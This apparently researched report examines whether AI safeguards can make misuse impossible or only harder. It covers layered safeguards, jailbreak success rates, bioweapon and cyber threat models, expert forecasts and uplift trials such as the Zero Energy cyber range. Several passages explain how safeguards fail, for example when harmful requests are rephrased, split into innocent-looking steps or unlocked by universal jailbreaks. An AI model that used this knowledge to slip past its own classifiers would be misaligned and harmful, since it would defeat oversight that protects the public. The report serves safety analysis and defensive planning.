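# AI safeguards against capable human attackers: can misuse be made impossible, or only harder?

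## What AI safeguards are and what it would mean to make misuse impossible

AI safeguards are the measures developers take to stop users from getting harmful help from an AI system. They range from identity checks to filters that block dangerous answers. *Safeguards in 2025+* (Davies, 2025) is a talk by the head of the safeguards team at the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Davies said the stakes were low in 2024 because, although attackers got round safeguards easily, most of what they extracted was not very worrying. Davies expected more capable models to raise the stakes and bring more sophisticated attackers.

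Suppose a developer has a model that could help an expert attack a power grid or make a pathogen more dangerous, and that hundreds of millions of people can use it. Nearly all of them want help with code or homework, but a few may have the skill and patience to use it for mass harm. Must the developer make that impossible, or is it enough to make it difficult, rare and quickly caught? A user base of this size is realistic. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had deployed Claude Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It withdrew the model in June 2026 on a government order that followed a reported jailbreak, which is a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

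### The layers a request meets

A school that runs an AI homework tutor faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It wants the tutor to give hints and never full answers, but some pupils want the full answers.

Access controls are the first layer of safeguards, and they determine who may use a model and which of its abilities each user gets. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small number of trusted partners who do defensive security work. Access controls rely on what the developer knows about the customer. They can't show what the customer will later ask the model to do, and a customer with a verified identity may still have bad intentions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still ranks access control as the most consequential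 layer because it determines whether a developer can enforce the later ones at all. But the review covers specialised biological models, which cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so the ranking may not apply to chatbots.

Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but the model has only the conversation to go on and cannot check who is writing. That matters most in "dual-use" fields, where the same work serves attack and defence. A tester hired to probe a company's network asks for much the same help as a criminal probing it. Anthropic explained in a July 2026 account of Fable 5's safeguards that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Refusal training also leaves the dangerous ability inside the model, where a jailbreak can reach it. Users can sometimes get harmful answers just by rephrasing a request or breaking it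 into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that scan requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for a hypothetical developer, in which one classifier checks each request before the model receives it and another checks the request and answer together before the user gets anything. The rules behind a classifier can be specific. Anthropic's, for example, allow the model to help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons agents. Because such a classifier has little information beyond the text of an exchange, it may miss a harmful project that someone has split into many innocent-looking requests.

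A safeguard can also block a harmless request, which is called a false positive. For example, the school's filter might block a pupil who wants to discuss a worked solution already printed in the textbook. Developers can reduce misses by accepting more false positives. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block a range of requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin", and made that range wider than in any earlier launch. The classifiers also block penetration testing, in which security professionals routinely break into systems with permission, until Anthropic has better controls to limit it to "known good actors". Because the access controls cannot distinguish authorised testers from criminals, the classifiers block both, so a gap in one layer causes false positives in another.

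Log review happens after the model has answered, so it can't block that answer. But it lets a developer use slower and more powerful classifiers than would be practical in a live conversation, and look for patterns across weeks of requests that wouldn't be alarming individually. The developer has to keep logs to do this. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks, although it said this had a real downside with customers. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer retains nothing. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a public test for these customers in November 2026 of a system that flags misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Logs don't cover what a user does away from the platform or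 with another company's model.

Account bans are the last layer of safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. A banned attacker keeps any answers already received and needs only a new account to continue. Clymer and colleagues would test bans separately from the other layers, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and their results would be more erratic. One team would try to get past the identity checks and open a new account. The developer would then add the time this took to the main testing team's score for each ban that team would have received.

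Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data and evaluate a model before release to decide what protection it needs. Neither practice acts on individual requests. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, lists both alongside monitoring, access control and post-training.

Since every layer has a blind spot, developers combine several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them, an approach called defence in depth. For example, the school's tutor declines to give answers, a filter scans for full solutions and a teacher reads the logs on Fridays. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and did so independently, one attack in a thousand would get through. That figure depends heavily on independence, and two filters that learned from similar examples may well fail on the same input. *Frontier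 Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends testing layers together as well as singly because parts that work correctly in isolation can still be vulnerable in combination.

### Who the attacker is and what a jailbreak is worth

A capable adversary is a person or group with the skill, time and money to search deliberately for ways past a safeguard and to act on what they get. At the school, this is a pupil who spends the whole half-term holiday trying wordings on the tutor and knows enough mathematics to use a partial answer. *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?*, an April 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, similarly distinguishes everyday users, whose attacks on hosted models had become far less likely to succeed, from determined attackers with deep technical expertise, who still found ways through.

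Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what an attacker could do with other available tools. The UK's AI Safety Institute measures it against tools such as internet search. If a student's textbook has the solutions in the back, an AI tutor that leaks them provides no uplift. Uplift also shrinks as other tools improve. In an example from Anthropic, a jailbroken model that found a famous software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been dangerous, but a model that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it.

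A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. For example, a wording might get the tutor to solve one problem about triangles. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour with the same technique, as when one wording works on every problem in the book. The difference matters because large attacks take many steps. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic expected the attackers it was most concerned about to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak would have to find a new one for almost every query.

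All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer then has no account to ban and no logs to review, and the user can delete the developer's instructions and switch off the classifiers. The only safeguards left are those built into the model, and the user can alter these by retraining it.

### Why an average error rate says little about an attacker

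Engineers often judge a system by its failure rate. This works fairly well for accidents, because ordinary users encounter faults at roughly the rate seen in testing. But an adversary searches for the faults that testing missed, discards failed attempts and keeps the one that works.

A safeguard that stops most attempts can still fail against someone who keeps trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a jailbreak attempt succeeds against each of dozens of models. For requests about chemical weapons, it gives 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in late 2026. If each attempt independently had a 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.986<sup>50</sup>, or about 51%, after 50 attempts, and about 94% after 200. Real attempts are not independent. Attackers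 learn from failure, which raises their chance of success, while bans and patches lower it.

The same rate can also overstate the danger. At 1.4%, an attacker who needs 40 separate answers, and must find a new way past the safeguards for each, would need nearly 2,900 attempts on average, and each attempt could be noticed. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it for all 40. Two models with the same average rate may therefore offer very different protection, depending on whether their failures are scattered or share a single cause, which can't be determined from the average.

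Developers therefore rely on red-teaming, authorised attempts to break a safeguard so that they can measure and improve it. The school might pay some older pupils to try to extract answers from the tutor before term starts. Red-teamers deliberately look for the worst case, but their time and skill limit what they find.

### Two standards and three senses of "impossible"

Under the impossibility standard, no attacker can obtain harmful help, however hard they try, so a safeguard fails the standard if a single attack succeeds. Few people who work on safeguards expect to meet it. Davies thought it would probably be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever, and Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model. These are judgements, not proofs, and a company that sells a product has an interest in a more lenient standard. But the record so far supports these judgements. The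 *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that attacks succeeded less often than a year before, but still at a relatively high rate.

The robustness standard requires that, for a stated kind of attacker, misuse stay below a stated rate or take more than a stated amount of effort. Clymer and colleagues show what meeting it would involve, using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Red-teamers work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many they fulfil against the hours they spend evading safeguards. The developer then converts hours into risk by estimating how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given amount of time and how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend. If an attack would take 100 hours with an unprotected model and the safeguards add 300, only people prepared to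 spend 400 hours remain a concern. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model and compares the remainder with the stated level.

The procedure's value depends on how well the developer describes the attacker. In the worked example, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A developer could fully satisfy that safety case without showing anything about whether its safeguards would stop a well-funded team of specialists. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to name the threat actors they have in mind, and the assumptions they are making, when they state what their safeguards must achieve.

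Much of the disagreement over the two standards comes from the word "impossible", which people use in three senses. In the first sense, misuse is impossible if a mathematical proof shows that no input can produce the harmful answer. Researchers are working on verification tools of this kind, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these tools rest on assumptions and the resulting models rarely perform competitively. Other proofs show that filters have limits.

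Misuse might instead be impossible because the model lacks the ability or the attacker lacks access. Jailbreaking cannot extract information that a model does not contain and cannot derive. This is the strongest sense of "impossible" that ordinary engineering can achieve, but it can still fail. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can restore missing knowledge by supplying it in the conversation or by further training, and that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material. Withholding access works as long as the developer chooses its partners well and nobody steals the model.

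Misuse can also be impossible in practice, meaning that a way through the safeguards exists but takes more resources than any relevant attacker will spend. This is the robustness standard set at a very high level, and the resources needed vary between models. Testers at the research organisation FAR.AI tried to establish what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were jailbroken for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. The resources needed can also fall suddenly when someone publishes a technique that took months to find.

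### What each kind of evidence can settle

Forecasts record what experts believe about attacks that have mostly not happened, and they help in judging how much protection is worthwhile. Capability trials measure uplift directly by comparing people with and without a model, but only under test conditions. Records of real misuse cover only the attackers whom developers caught. A mathematical proof can establish that no filter of a certain type catches everything, but not how hard it is to exploit the gap. A successful red-team attack shows that a safeguard can be bypassed with that much effort, while a failed one shows only what one team could not do in the time it had. Experiments in removing capability test whether a model can lack dangerous knowledge and stay useful. The Fable 5 episode is evidence of how a government and a developer responded when they had to decide how much one jailbreak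 mattered.

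## Threat scenarios and expert forecasts

Most public discussion of catastrophic misuse concerns two scenarios. In one, attackers disable critical systems such as power grids, water supplies, banks or hospitals. In the other, they engineer a pathogen and start a pandemic. Analysts usually divide a scenario into stages to see where a defence might interrupt the attack. For example, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) matches proposals for reducing biological risk to the steps an attacker would have to complete. Both scenarios can be divided into four broad stages: planning the attack, acquiring the means, building the weapon and carrying the attack out.

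### How the two scenarios differ

Attackers who want to disrupt a critical system must first choose a target and learn how it operates. They then need to gain access, obtain tools and adapt them to that system, cause the disruption, and keep it going while engineers try to end it. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine after months inside the utilities' networks. The operators restored supply within about six hours, partly because staff could still work the switches by hand. Nearly all the work of such an attack happens on computers, so an AI agent could in principle do much of it instead of just explaining it. Attackers can also easily try again and quickly see what worked.

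A biological attack goes through the same stages, but most of the work after planning is physical. The attackers need biological material, equipment and people who can do reliable laboratory work. A chatbot can advise them but can't do that work itself. The possible harm is also far greater, because an infection that passes between people keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker. Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that almost all modern bioterrorist attacks used substances such as anthrax or ricin, which harmed dozens of people at a time and did not spread from person to person.

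The stages also help in judging how much AI could matter. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting through planning and a 1% chance of getting through building. Help with planning could at most double the overall chance of success, while help with building could multiply it by up to a hundred. Much of the dispute about biological risk is over which kind of help AI provides. Having many stages protects the defender less than it may appear, because a failed attacker can often start again. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of work at the policy research organisation RAND, contrasts this with the defenders' position, in which one missed pathogen could cause a global catastrophe.

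### Four kinds of attacker

A lone novice lacks knowledge, practical skill, equipment and the experience to work out why something failed. AI might supply the knowledge and some of the troubleshooting. User-facing safeguards work best against this attacker, because a novice needs a lot of help and can't easily disguise the request as expert work. Refusals, classifiers and bans add to the effort an attack takes, and a supplier that checks its customers can decline to sell the materials. Clymer and colleagues wrote their example safety case about this kind of attacker. Novices are a more immediate concern in cyber attacks, where an AI agent might do the skilled work for them.

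Trained individuals, such as a working biologist or a professional security tester, have real skill in one field and may have legitimate access to a laboratory or a client's network, but they lack a team. A general-purpose model could stand in for a specialist consultant, according to RAND analysts whose work appears in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Safeguards have more trouble with these attackers because they pass identity checks and their requests resemble ordinary work. Log review is more likely than a classifier to catch them. Colleagues and laboratory safety officers may also notice things that an AI company can't.

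Organised groups have money, people and time. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had all of these and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. Such a group often lacks some specific expertise, and recruiting for it risks exposure. AI might supply that expertise without adding a recruit who could talk. The group can also open many accounts, spend months searching for a jailbreak, or buy the hardware to run an open-weight model. Police and intelligence work therefore matters more against organised groups. RAND's analysts also want AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs, because a pattern may be visible only when someone combines them.

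A state programme already has most of what it needs, including laboratories, specialists and legal cover, and it may be able to train its own models or steal someone else's. AI would mainly make it faster, and user-facing safeguards hardly affect it. States have had other reasons to hold back from biological attacks. The US think tank CNAS (2024) judged large-scale biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. States have shown less restraint with cyber attacks. For example, the United States has charged Russian military intelligence officers over the blackout in Ukraine.

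RAND's August 2026 report, with Guerra as lead author, covers only biological events roughly ten times as severe as COVID-19 or worse. The team sorted attackers into six profiles, from individuals or small groups with few resources to a state that nearly matches the United States in AI and life sciences. ScholarPeer reports that they found a trade-off between disruption and deterrence. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but a state can get round most such barriers and mostly has to be deterred. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. The report recommends nine overlapping defences. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes them as ways to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attacks. Several would be less effective if the United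 States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

This argument relies on attackers' means and motives and includes no count of attacks stopped. Deterrence works only on a government that expects others to trace an attack back to it, and it can't prevent accidents. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

### People who already control the system

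All of these attackers are outside the AI company. People who already control a model, such as an executive, an employee with privileged access or a government that takes over a developer, might also use it to seize power or to watch and suppress opponents. User-facing safeguards don't address this, because these people can switch off the classifiers or use a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. Security against theft doesn't help either when they have permission to use the model.

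A developer could stop every outside attacker and still leave the danger of misuse by its own executives almost unchanged. Other measures might reduce that danger, such as requiring several people to approve any use of an unrestricted model, keeping internal logs that no single executive can delete, and telling outsiders enough that a small conspiracy would have trouble staying secret. Refusal training could also help a little, because if the standard model refuses, an executive has to request the unrestricted one, which gives colleagues a chance to object.

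### Defences outside the model

Model safeguards may do less against biological attacks than against cyber attacks, even when they work. Kaelber (2026), a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, argues this in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* on the grounds that the key AI tools for biological design are not chatbots. Much of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model.

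Screening DNA orders targets the stage at which an attacker acquires the means for an attack. Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Under the mandatory screening Guerra describes, suppliers would verify that each customer is a legitimate researcher, check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and record it so investigators could trace it. The heads of the leading AI companies endorsed this kind of approach in June 2026. Screening has the advantage of working regardless of which AI model, if any, the attacker used.

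The weak point of screening is its reliance on fixed lists. Researchers have shown that open-source design software could produce variants that screening tools did not reliably catch, though they later patched the gap. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues more broadly that fixed lists won't be enough once novel organisms become relatively easy to design. Guerra adds that some attackers can grow biological material themselves and don't need a supplier. Guerra would also limit access to the most dangerous biological datasets, but acknowledges that this could slow life-saving research.

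Outbreak detection gives health authorities more time to contain a release, though it can't prevent one. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* cites mSCAPE, a British programme that analyses genetic material from samples to find and track emerging pathogens. Although it wasn't built to find AI-made viruses, it may help because scientists using it don't have to know exactly what they are looking for.

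Detection also supports deterrence. Most experts expect an attacker to use biological agents covertly, so a workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, treats timely detection and attribution as central. An attacker who sees other outbreaks contained quickly may also hold back because an attack would probably achieve little, which strategists call deterrence by denial. According to the summary, the necessary technologies were largely available, but nobody had yet combined them into a working system.

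The equivalent for critical systems is hardening, in which operators install security updates promptly, separate control equipment from the public internet, keep backups and practise running without computers. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England, two months after Microsoft issued an update for the flaw it used. Hospitals and water companies often update slowly because their equipment is old and has to keep running. AI that finds flaws can help them if they install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws.

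### Are skill, materials and motive the real limits?

Some biologists doubt that AI changes much. Kaelber names two, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who know AI well and have worked on designing synthetic viruses.

People who think the bioweapons threat is exaggerated point mainly to the practical skill required. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* summarises a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which traces exaggerated fears to three misconceptions: that biological weapons are cheap and easy because they need no rare material comparable to nuclear fuel, that any knowledge of biology transfers to weapons work, and that new technology will let untrained people succeed. But much laboratory skill is tacit. People acquire it by practice, often beside someone who already has it, and a correct written answer conveys little of it. The historical record is consistent with this view. CNAS found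 that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success.

The need for materials and motive further limits who could carry out a biological attack. Kaelber thinks dismissing the threat breeds complacency, but accepts that AI won't let anyone manufacture viruses without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. Few people who want to kill large numbers of strangers are also willing to spend years on difficult laboratory work.

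Those who are more worried accept that these limits are real but say they are weakening. Kaelber cites the design of proteins that bind to a chosen target. Perhaps one design in a thousand worked in 2022, but about half did by 2025, so a small team could make progress at low cost. In August 2026 scientists reported in the journal *Science* that AI models had designed new viruses, although these infect only bacteria. Guerra stresses that the work took elite scientists in well-equipped laboratories and that AI models can't yet design viruses that infect people. This supports the sceptics' view of who could do such work today. But Guerra also expects that AI agents could someday operate the specialist design tools themselves, which would reduce the expertise a user needs.

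The sceptics' argument is strongest for a lone novice. It is weaker for a trained biologist who lacks one piece of expertise, and it has little force for cyber attacks, which need no laboratory.

### What experts forecast

The most detailed forecasts concern biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI acquired each of 13 abilities.

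The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives a median risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

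So the experts thought that safeguards could be very valuable without being perfect. But the 0.4% forecast reflects the combined effect of a measure on the model and one outside it, so it can't show what model safeguards would achieve alone. It also depends on how well respondents expected protection against jailbreaks to work, which may differ from how well it does work.

Most of the experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but by April 2025, a few months after the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Taken literally, the median expert's answers now implied a risk of 1.5% a year.

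A later survey showed no sign of a fivefold jump in risk. Some months after the o3 result, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the later one had different participants and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

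This panel also predicted the result of a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without chatbots. The median forecaster expected 27% of the chatbot group to complete the three core tasks, but only 5% did, compared with 7% of those who had the internet alone. The virologists' median forecast was the least accurate, at 40%. After learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered the risk question again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

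Estimates are much higher in surveys that ask a broader question. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 experts put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe by 2030 at 12% with current protections and above 20% without them, according to InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on Axios's coverage. Spread evenly over about four years, 12% is roughly 3% a year, ten times the figure for epidemics. At least part of the gap comes from the study's definition of catastrophe, which included any event that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A cyber attack might reach the financial threshold without killing anyone.

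Older forecasts suggest that AI contributes little to the 0.3% baseline. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects several, including a 2008 survey that gave a 30% chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than a million people by 2100. That is about 0.4% a year if the risk is constant, and the survey was done long before capable chatbots existed.

### How far to trust the numbers

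A scenario shows that a chain of events is conceivable. Adding detail makes the scenario more vivid, but each extra step that has to go right makes it less likely. Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that a confident answer on whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound explanation of how it would increase that risk and a robust way to test the explanation. Scenarios can help develop such an explanation, but they don't test whether it is correct.

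Forecasts of rare events are hard to check. If the true risk of a large human-caused epidemic were 0.3% a year, the probability of a decade without one would be about 97%. At 1.5% a year, it would still be about 86%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore provide little evidence about which estimate was better. Forecasts of epidemics also don't measure how often attacks would succeed, since the same probability could reflect many weak attempts or a few dangerous ones. Parry and colleagues' definition of "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, which safeguards against malicious users would not prevent.

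Forecasters also disagreed widely around the median. In the later panel's first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately gave a median estimate of 0.18%, which fell to 0.10% after they saw the results. That is slight evidence for the lower estimates, but the group is small and the researchers acknowledge that their cut-off for this group was arbitrary.

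Even rough numbers can help set priorities. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, which would justify considerable spending on safeguards. But a government that took the 0.005% estimate seriously would probably spend its money elsewhere.

The forecasters indicated that their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. They expected the chatbot group's success rate to reach only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, although the earlier panel had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written tests.

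## Trials of what AI adds to an attacker's abilities

Without measurements, forecasters have to guess how much AI would help an attacker. Researchers measure this in two main ways. In a comparison trial, one group of people attempts a task with AI while another uses ordinary tools, and the difference in their results is the uplift. In an autonomous test, the model works alone on a realistic task and researchers record how far it gets.

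When a trial randomly assigns participants to work with or without the AI, researchers can attribute a large difference in results to the AI. But these trials are slow and expensive, and the results depend on how well the participants use the model. Autonomous tests are much easier to repeat. However, they have no comparison group, so researchers have to infer how much the model adds from what an attacker could have done without it. These tests suit cyber attacks better than laboratory work, which a model can't do by itself.

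Researchers often switch safeguards off for both kinds of study, because otherwise a developer might mistake a model's refusal for a lack of ability. With safeguards off, the studies measure the help an attacker would have after jailbreaking the model, after stealing it or with authorised access to an unrestricted version. Developers need this information to decide how strong their safeguards must be. The studies don't measure how many attackers would get that far, which is a matter for red-teaming.

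### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish. On 1 December 2026 it published results from its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which imitates the IT network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, reviewed its design.

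AISI left a weak route in earlier ranges for models to find. Zero Energy has no such route, so a model has to discover its own. The network has automated security controls, but no human defenders watch it.

AISI gave the task to three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never broke in, but it might have done so with more time, more computing or different instructions.

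The newest model was also the cheapest to use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. News reports focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50. Some also compared the five hours with AISI's five months of work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building one, and does not show how long human attackers would need.

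By the usual statistical standard, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate for the model as low as about 78%. The difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker, at least on a network where nobody is watching, because two attempts at 78% would give a 95% chance of getting in.

The low cost matters for the robustness standard. If an unprotected model can do the work for less than $200, nearly all of an attacker's expense has to come from the model's safeguards and the target's own defences.

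### How far ability moved in 2026

The best result on AISI's ranges in April 2026 was much weaker. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, poorly defended company network that did have a planted route. AISI estimated that the 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

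Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the equipment that runs industrial processes. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Cooling Tower result is arguably more relevant to attacks on critical systems, since Zero Energy imitates an office network with no power station or water plant.

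Within eight months, the best result went from occasional success on a weak network to consistent success on a hardened one. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said no model had been expected to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The size of the improvement is harder to measure, because AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and its published results for Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is more direct, because all three attacked the same network.

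That contrast is also the closest the test comes to measuring uplift. An attacker relying on the July model would apparently have made no progress, while one with either Astra model would have got in. To get in, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Preparing only for known techniques gives a defender less protection against such an attacker.

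OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at this level, mainly because they met the second condition.

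### What live defenders would change

A setup error let the models reach more of the internal network than AISI intended, as if an attacker had already gained a foothold, although they had no login credentials. The test is therefore better evidence about what a model can do once inside a network than about whether it can get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

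The lack of a security team is a more serious gap, because staff on a real network may notice an intruder, cut off access and repair the damage. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause harm on a live network. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

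Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, suggest that models' ability to evade detection has improved much less than their other skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. An attacker who can break in but is caught half-way may still do damage, especially at night or in an organisation with few security staff, but would find it harder to keep a power grid or hospital out of action.

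Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with its results on Zero Energy, which the model solved in every completed run. The most likely explanation is that "hardened" covers a wide range of protection. AISI followed many standard defensive practices when it built Zero Energy, but a target could have more protections, including people who respond to alarms. The head start may also have helped the model.

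The NCSC takes a similar middle position. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency's warning that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that do not meet the standards of the government's basic security schemes. It thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if they respond in time. It tells organisations to install security updates within hours and to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

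AISI, by contrast, cautions that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than this one network required. The test may understate what the models can do on an undefended network and still overstate what they could do against an alert security team.

The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, based on AISI's finding that they trail the leading models by four to six months. AISI has cautioned that this lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce more recent jumps in ability, such as Mythos Preview's. If the NCSC is right, safeguards on OpenAI's models will keep this ability from most attackers for about a year at most. That could still be valuable if organisations use the time to fix their networks.

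### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers have to study people to measure uplift in laboratory work. The largest published trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), whose result forecasters had tried to predict. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave each up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

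Only nine people succeeded at the core tasks, four with chatbots (5%) and five without (7%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times.

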